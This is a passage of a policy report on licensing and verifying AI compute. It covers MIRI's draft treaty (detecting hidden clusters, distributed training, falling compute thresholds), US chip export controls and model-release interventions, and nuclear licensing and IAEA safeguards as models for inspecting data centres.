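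Scher and colleagues cite the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Bombing a data centre in China would be far riskier for the United States, and Chinese leaders would know this when deciding whether to cheat. Barnett (2026), who helped write the draft, lists weak deterrence in *The Closing Window* among the developments that could make such an agreement unworkable. But Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI projects would probably also be worried enough to enforce the ban on others.

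A member could leave after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable all its covered clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that such terms are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China each disable the other's chips.

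### Finding sites that nobody declared

The hardest part of the agreement is finding clusters that their owners or governments want to hide. Large sites are much easier to find than small ones, but a medium-sized site can complete a banned run quickly. The table gives Scher and colleagues' training times for each size of cluster, under the same assumptions as before, and their judgement of how hard each would be to find and when the authorities could expect to have registered it.

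| H100s at the site | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | easy | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | probably fairly easy | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | quite difficult below this size | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | harder still | year 2 |

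The last row conflicts with the agreement, which gives governments 120 days to declare every covered cluster. Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips to take two years, so most countries would probably miss the deadline even if they acted in good faith. A separate deadline for each size of cluster would be more realistic. Scher and colleagues consider this option but worry that it would give governments more time to hide chips.

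Most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities, so the first ten days of searching should locate the majority. However, the danger depends on the number of chips still hidden, not their share of the total. A thousand chips, a tiny fraction of the world's stock, could finish a banned training run in under two weeks.

Satellites can detect a site with 10,000 H100s by its size, electrical substations and heat. Inspectors could also visit places that draw unusual amounts of electricity, including aluminium smelters, to check for hidden chips. These methods are much less useful for a site with 1,000 H100s, which would need only about 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Investigators would have to rely more on records and interviews. They could compare the register with the sales records of chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server companies such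 as Dell, and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. For the smallest clusters, governments could also offer to buy the chips or run sting operations against illegal dealers.

Many of these methods are less reliable when a government is hiding chips than when it is looking for chips that a private owner has hidden. Sales records can still help, because even a secret military project probably bought its chips from a company that kept records. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China outside those records. China also makes some of its own chips, and its officials could alter the accounts before foreign inspectors saw them. The United States could hide chips in military and intelligence data centres, where it would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

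For these cases, the agreement relies on spies and whistleblowers. It would ban punishing anyone who reports a hidden site in good faith, and other members would offer that person and their family asylum. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and researchers, and some of them may share the fears that led to the agreement. The risk of being reported would deter a company. An authoritarian government that can threaten an informer's relatives has more reason to expect silence, even if other countries have promised them asylum.

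### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also avoid building a large site by training one model across many small ones. Each site typically holds a copy of the model, trains it on a different part of the data, and regularly combines its changes with those of the others. Companies already do something similar on a large scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and predicts that limits on electricity will make this more common.

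The agreement has always counted chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so this kind of training would be illegal without a declaration, though it could still be hard to detect. MIRI originally relied on the connection limit of 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links inside a data centre but faster than almost any home internet connection. It expected training over slower links to be impractical.

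In April 2026 a MIRI researcher reported that this protection was too weak. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation, based on published experiments, of how well training would work across many small sites. An evader could have gathered thousands of chips in groups below the limit, and if investigators found one group, its owner could have denied that it was part of a larger operation. MIRI therefore added a second limit, under which a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model a site can handle, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

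According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many sites. A government that wanted the model badly enough would pay double, so the number of sites is the better deterrent. The operation would need tens of thousands of them, each with technicians who could talk, and inspecting one might reveal its links to the rest. MIRI concludes that an evader would be very unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That is plausible for a company, but a government could use its own soldiers as technicians, and the simulation extrapolates to scales nobody has tried.

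Barnett is more cautious. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but a competent adversary might disguise it. Leading AI companies also keep publishing research that makes training over long distances more efficient, so the simulation could soon be out of date. The agreement would ban this research.

### When the same model needs less computation

Fixed thresholds become weaker as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. On that assumption, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give inspectors the same assurance. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

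The threefold figure comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. More recent estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who co-wrote that study, gave a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), released a month after the draft agreement, looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. It estimated that the computation needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the researcher combined the results, and forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year.

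The table shows what these rates would do to the draft's two main limits.

| Annual fall in computation needed | Source | One H100 can do the work of 16 after | After a year, a 10^24 FLOP run equals an earlier run of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 4 years | 2 × 10^24 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 2.5 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 14 months | 10^25 |
| 20× | MIRI, forecast | 11 months | 2 × 10^25 |
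| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 8.5 months | 5 × 10^25 |

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly because it was slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Even at their own rate of threefold progress a year, that margin would have disappeared by August 2026. At a tenfold rate, a developer could by then have trained a better model than DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the ban. They suggest that the technical body might have to reduce the site limit to eight H100s, but at the tenfold rate this would offset less than four months of progress.

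The high estimates are unreliable because researchers often don't know how much computation a company used, and few models reach any given level of ability, so a trend may depend on a handful of data points. Ho acknowledges a criticism that his earlier method could overstate the rate ninefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other sources with lower figures: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guesses about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate about threefold. The draft's assumption is therefore defensible as a low estimate, but it is a poor basis for a treaty because negotiators need limits that still work if progress is fast.

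Banning large runs might also slow progress in efficiency, because some improvements save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this, having measured a gain of only about eightfold in models trained with around 10^15 FLOP, compared with a well-known estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade for the field as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown in which improvements that work equally well at every scale produced only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. If that rate held under the agreement, the thresholds would last for decades.

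I would not rely on it, however, and neither does Ho.

The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also thinks that much of the recent progress came from better training data, which can help small runs as well. Stronger models can supply such data. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed 3% of the computation. The agreement would leave today's strongest models in use, so developers could keep using them to teach smaller ones. This would spread existing abilities to smaller machines, although it might not create new abilities.

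Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computation. The agreement would ban work on faster AI chips and work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so keeping track of most of them is conceivable. But a researcher can develop an idea without a data centre, and Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Tracking people would also achieve much less if AI systems did the research. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported early signs that AI was making contributors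 to OpenAI's Codex programming tool more productive.

### Objections to the agreement

Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement the world would go without the benefits of better AI, investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses, and that people could keep using existing models. The argument depends heavily on that 10%. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. A government that put the chance of extinction at 1% might still want strict licences, but it would have less reason to ban large training runs altogether.

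MIRI argues against waiting for clearer evidence of danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and stopping afterwards is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but according to Barnett a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, and such a cluster could be too small for the agreement to cover. The model's owner could delete it but could not prove to a rival that no copies remained. This difficulty is the strongest argument for acting early, and it also means that the agreement becomes less adequate with each more powerful model that companies release before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research much, and negotiators would have to make that judgement again.

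Military secrecy could prevent an agreement even between governments that wanted one. The draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Barnett adds that satellite images, electricity records and purchase records could replace some visits, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties. But inspectors can count missiles without learning what is in a country's intelligence databases, while the machines they need to check in a military data centre may hold that information.

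Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen, and suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They consider the alternative worse, arguing that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. The Council would also give Washington and Beijing lasting control over how countries outside it use AI, and the comparison does little to reassure those countries.

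### Reaching the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and describe six stages through which the United States and China might get there:

1. The two governments promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
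2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other every year where their data centres are, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking chip use.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the distribution of power.
6. Developers build it under continued international supervision.

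The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to open in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. In their announcements, the governments have not mentioned exchanging lists of data centres, which would be far more useful to future inspectors than the channel. The stages have no dates, and factories would keep making chips while diplomats worked through the first three. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. Both measures would make later inspections easier, and a government could adopt them without first deciding whether to ban anything.

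## How the United States already licenses AI chips and data centres

The United States already uses export controls to decide which foreign data centres may have the best AI chips. These controls exist mainly to keep the chips away from China, and they do not limit what an approved site may train, but they are the nearest working example of a licence tied to particular AI sites. Since June 2026 the government has also been deciding, with much weaker legal authority, when American companies may release their most powerful models.

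### How an exporter gets a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences. The seller's application states the type, number and value of the chips, who will receive them, who will use them and for what. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and could in principle reach the president within 90 days. A licence usually lasts four years and can carry conditions, such as a ban on resale.

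The controls still apply after the chips are delivered. A buyer who wants to send them to another country, or sometimes to another company in the same country, may need a new licence. An applicant who is refused a licence can appeal within the department, but the export control statute keeps most of these decisions out of the courts.

### Approving a data centre in advance

A large data centre receives chips over many months, and a separate licence for each order would be slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened to data centres a scheme that had served trusted companies in China and India since 2007. The Bureau examines a site once, and suppliers can then ship approved chips to it without individual licences. The law firm King & Spalding listed the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Pakistan among the eligible countries.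 Data centres in China could not apply.

The applicant describes its owners, the chips it wants, its current and expected customers, and how it protects its building and network. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations as of August 2026, the operator needs a credible plan or a good record on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. It must also respect human rights and American export law. The operator, its parent companies, its subsidiaries and their staff must have no ties to the military and intelligence users defined in the export rules.

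The Bureau of Industry and Security can also require promises from the host government, regular reports, and the operator's help with on-site reviews. It lists the name and location of every authorised data centre in the regulations. A committee of officials from several departments must agree unanimously to add a site, but can remove one by majority vote.

The on-site reviews and the procedure for removing a site fill two gaps in ControlAI's briefs, but the American conditions concern who gets to use the chips. An authorised operator could run a training job of any size for an acceptable customer without giving the reviewers a reason to object.

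### From worldwide quotas to individual deals

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely, set quotas for most other countries, and kept the strictest limits for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' parameters, unless developers had published them.

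The Bureau set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The standard quota of 790 million TPP per country through 2027 was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Companies could also apply for Validated End User status, either for a single country or, if based in the United States or an allied country, for sites in many countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, chips sent to companies with this status would not count against the host country's quota.

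A treaty might contain similar quotas, but the United States set these on its own. It put Poland, a NATO ally, in the middle group without any negotiation by Poland. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear in the meantime whether some parts still applied.

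The administration turned to individual deals. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large as their own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A promise to invest in America is not evidence that chips in Abu Dhabi are secure, so it is hard to tell from these approvals what standard a third country would have to meet.

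The United States also loosened its policy towards China for a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allowed case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, that officials had previously been expected to refuse. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an applicant's corporate structure alone can disqualify it from this review. President Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips matching the H200's specifications. Chips bound for China must pass through the United States for independent testing and so incur the tariff, which means the government earns money from sales that its own officials approve. ControlAI's plan to fund a regulator from fees has the same conflict of interest.

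Early in 2026, officials considered basing licence conditions on the size of the cluster. Small purchases would have had a light review, while the largest clusters would have needed commitments from the host government. The Commerce Department did not adopt this form of tiered licensing.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

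Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that share their work and data as a single system count as one. The rule also requires a licence for any export of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think diversion is likely, but it largely exempts American companies operating there.

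Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company with 4,000 H100s, is Malaysian and has its data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Its supplier would need a licence for any new chips. Tarn could rent 700 of its existing H100s to Chinese developers without a licence. If it later raised the number to 1,000, it would need one, even for chips that had arrived years earlier for another purpose. If Tarn was already renting out 1,000 when the rule appeared, it would have 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions".

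A customer that stayed just below the limit could still do a lot of training. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft bans training, and about 13 months to reach ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, because the rule adds up chips only within one data centre or linked group. The rule is a reasonable way to identify large customers, but it does not require anyone to find out what they are computing.

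The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The Bureau, which issues the licences, is therefore far from the independent regulator ControlAI has in mind. Morrison Foerster object that the rule makes contestable claims about the legality of data centres that served Chinese companies before it took effect. Operators had good reason to rely on the Bureau's earlier opinions, and a regulator that changes its view of past conduct will find it harder to persuade companies to disclose what they are doing now.

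### Checking where the chips went

The Bureau's officers carry out end-use checks, visiting a buyer before the Bureau approves a licence or after the goods arrive. In the early 2020s they made somewhat more than a thousand checks a year, covering exports of every kind. In 2023 one export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. One person could not have monitored the region's data centres, even with no other goods to check.

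The officers also need the host government's permission. China agreed to such visits in 2004 but often delayed them. In October 2022 the Bureau said it would put a company on a list that makes American goods harder to buy if the host government had not allowed a check within 60 days. After another 60 days, it could move the company to a stricter list. By December, China had allowed enough visits for about two dozen of its companies to come off the first list. The deadline and automatic penalty had worked better than a general promise to cooperate, at least for companies that needed American goods.

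Criminal cases show how easily paperwork can mislead. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. At about $31,000 a chip, $160 million would buy some 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the number Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought into China. Seizures may therefore reveal little about the total number smuggled.

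*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a chip scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats in the House of Representatives want records of a diversion investigation in Singapore that involves Nvidia, and are looking into whether officials mishandled it. At present only Congress, the courts and the press can check how well American officials are doing this job. An international inspectorate would let other countries check too.

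### Permission to release a model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify for review and, if it was, to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

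Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order barred foreigners from using them, according to Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

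Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare) and makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). No single step amounted to a licence, but other companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat a government request as optional. The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in August and has refused to publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

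Conner is right that the government can now stop a release, which makes its consent a licence in practice. But the law does not require companies to ask first, and the June order against Anthropic came after the models were public. The government's power is closer to a power to recall models, which leads companies to ask permission before release. It also does not cover training or internal use, the gap Smith saw in licensing only the release.

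Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would have blocked it immediately. Export control law gave the government another way to act, with little judicial review.

Critics disagree about the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, which had been in dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Conner also points to that dispute, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, sees the episode as evidence that companies need more stable regulation.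 If the government had published its criteria and explained how the two models failed to meet them, outsiders could have judged whether the withdrawal was fair.

### Amodei's plan for outside testing

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 took a milder, voluntary approach. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it encouraged companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could serve as resident inspectors, but a company that admits them voluntarily can presumably also ask them to leave.

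Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make this access compulsory for all frontier developers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the rest of his plan. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testing organisations they license, would examine models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of human control. The government could block training as well as release, under "a well-defined administrative process". Amodei also proposes that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one; Anthropic currently waits 14 days.

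Amodei's plan would close the gap before release, but like ControlAI's plan, it needs officials or testers who can tell whether a model is dangerous. It would regulate developers and their models but would not license data centres. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

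David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Regulatory capture means companies shaping regulation to suit themselves. Anthropic can afford evaluators and mandatory tests more easily than a smaller rival, so Smith's warning about entrenching large companies applies. But the rules would cover only frontier developers and would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Who writes the thresholds and who chooses the testers would be a better test of the charge, but Amodei's outline leaves both to later legislation.

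### What a reciprocal treaty could borrow

Treaty negotiators could copy several parts of the American system almost directly. The November rule sets a numerical limit in units that chip makers already calculate, counts linked sites together, and requires a new licence when an operator changes how it uses its chips. The Validated End User programme shows how to combine a public list of approved sites with on-site reviews. The 60-day deadline for end-use checks could address a problem in MIRI's draft, which lets China and the United States each block inspections at home. If a country that refused a visit automatically lost access to chips, no vote against it would be needed.

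That penalty works only against countries that depend on American technology. The operator of a data centre in Riyadh accepts American reviewers to get Nvidia's chips, but Saudi officials cannot demand to inspect a data centre in Virginia in return. More than half of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and most of it does not need an export licence. A treaty would have to cover that capacity and Chinese clusters built with Chinese chips on the same terms. The United States has tested its methods almost entirely on other countries' sites, so its experience is little guide to how American companies would respond to foreign inspectors.

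Export controls also conflict with the aims of a treaty. They are meant to leave China with less computing power, while a treaty needs China to join and to believe that it will be treated like the other parties. Amodei wants strict rules at home as well as tight controls on Chinese access to chips and foreign data centres. The controls could help the United States negotiate if it were willing to relax them in return for inspections. If it intended to keep them whatever China did, China would have less reason to accept inspectors.

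Frequent changes to US export rules are a further problem. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States issued worldwide quotas, abandoned them, made separate deals with Gulf states, eased exports to China and then restricted Chinese use of rented chips. A government can change its own export policy this often, but another state will not open its data centres to inspectors in exchange for terms that might disappear within months. Treaty licences would need published criteria, written reasons for refusals, notice of changes, and a right of appeal to someone outside the government that made the decision.

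Some discretion would still be useful, because a dangerous model might not fit criteria that negotiators wrote years earlier. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic took effect quickly and kept the models offline for 19 days. MIRI's draft sets a 30-day limit for emergency changes to thresholds, and a treaty could set the same limit for emergency licence suspensions. The government that ordered a suspension would have to show the other parties its evidence within that time.

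## Nuclear licences and international safeguards

Two authorities oversee each nuclear power plant in Japan. The national regulator licenses it, mainly to prevent accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, does not issue licences but sends inspectors to check that nobody has taken uranium or plutonium from the plant for weapons. These inspectors do not assess whether the plant is run safely. A data centre treaty would need both kinds of check, and both have been used in nuclear power for more than fifty years.

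### How a reactor gets an American licence

Under the older of its two main licensing procedures, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first grants a construction permit, then considers a separate application for an operating licence when the plant is nearly finished. Almost all of today's American reactors were licensed this way. The owner therefore risks spending billions on a plant and then being unable to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, after years of argument over whether people living nearby could escape an accident.

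In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Before loading fuel, the owner must show that the finished plant passes the inspections and tests listed in the licence. A combined licence would suit data centres better than two separate ones, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years and an owner could not afford to leave them idle during a second application.

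The applicant's main document is a safety analysis report, which runs to thousands of pages. It describes the reactor's design, the site and its risk of earthquakes and floods, and works through accidents such as a burst cooling pipe to show that people nearby would be safe. NRC engineers question the applicant and write their own evaluation, and a committee of outside experts reviews the application separately. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on AI developers in the same way. Nuclear engineers can calculate how fast a reactor heats up when it loses its cooling water, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a model that does not exist yet.

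Federal law requires a hearing before the NRC permits construction, even if nobody objects. People who live nearby can ask for a contested hearing if they identify a specific fault in the application and offer some evidence. A panel, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, then decides the dispute.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They have offices there and can go where they like, and the regulations forbid plant staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC reassigns inspectors after seven years at most, so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

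Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down by the end of 2001 to look for cracks, but had let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that worry about the cost to the owner had influenced this decision.

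Nuclear licences are slow and expensive to obtain. Southern Company applied for a combined licence for two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. NuScale, a designer of small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval, and the NRC then took about three and a half years to review it. If the largest AI training runs double in size every six months, they grow more than 200-fold in the time the NRC took to license Vogtle. An AI regulator that took this long would be approving plans that were out of date.

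### Whether licensing stifled the industry

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump largely blames the NRC for the decline of American nuclear power. The order's preamble says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. New rules were especially expensive when they came during construction. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC demanded changes to half-built plants, and their owners had to redo finished work while paying high interest on their loans.

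However, the NRC has also licensed many reactors that were never built. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued combined licences for fourteen large reactors. Companies started building four and finished two, both at the Vogtle plant. The owners of the other two, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Most of the overrun came after the licence was issued, from incomplete designs, inexperienced suppliers and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors. Cheap natural gas had also made nuclear power less attractive. Licensing probably made reactors more expensive, but it does not explain why utilities that already had licences did not build.

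The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. According to Power Magazine, it also set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running. In March 2026 the NRC finished new licensing rules, called Part 53. The NRC explains that the older rules were written around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half. A 2023 analysis of an earlier draft, cited in Nucleation Capital's *NRC Unveils Final Part 53*, put the saving at between $54 million and $68 million for one applicant.

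Applicants will still need a defensible safety case, and will have to keep their risk analysis up to date for as long as the plant exists, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. A data centre licence would need a similar duty to update the risk analysis, since an operator may replace most of its chips several times in the life of the building.

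NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect in May, also loosens the procedure for hearings that the law requires. The order also told the NRC to create a process for licensing small reactors in large numbers, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). An AI regulator could do the same for data centres by approving a standard building once and then checking only what differs at each site. In March, officials expected to have all the new rules ready by the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

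The reforms have come with more political control. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair of the NRC, three months after dismissing the two Democrats at the Federal Trade Commission. It is too early to say whether faster reviews will miss dangerous faults, because a reactor design error can take decades to cause an accident.

### One plant under safeguards

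The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other members, including Iran, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr is a good example of ordinary safeguards because inspectors still go there, although they have lost access to the country's other nuclear sites.

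Safeguards begin when a government declares its nuclear sites. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, three of them at Bushehr, and one smaller location that uses nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists what Iran must provide for each: accounts of the material, design information, and enough access for inspectors to check both. The plant's operator keeps the records, and a national authority sends them to the IAEA in Vienna.

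Inspectors compare the building with its design information. They look for anything missing from the drawings, such as an extra door or pipe through which someone could remove material, and they return when the building changes. In *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, Kristine Madden, an IAEA evaluator, advises nuclear companies to think about inspectors before construction starts. Doing so would also help with data centres, because one with a single loading bay would be easier to watch than one with ten.

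The accounts are simple for a power reactor. Its uranium comes in fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal tubes with serial numbers, and the reactor at Bushehr holds 163 of them. If the books show 300 assemblies on the site in January, 50 arrivals and no departures, inspectors should find 350 in December. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, gas or liquid have to weigh and sample it, and inspectors calculate

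material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. A 1% error would be 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, but does not prevent it. Each seal has unique markings, which inspectors record beforehand so that they can recognise a replacement. Cameras in tamper-evident boxes photograph the hall where the plant keeps its used fuel, often enough that nobody could move a fuel assembly between two pictures. Inspectors call the result continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they have to count or measure the material again.

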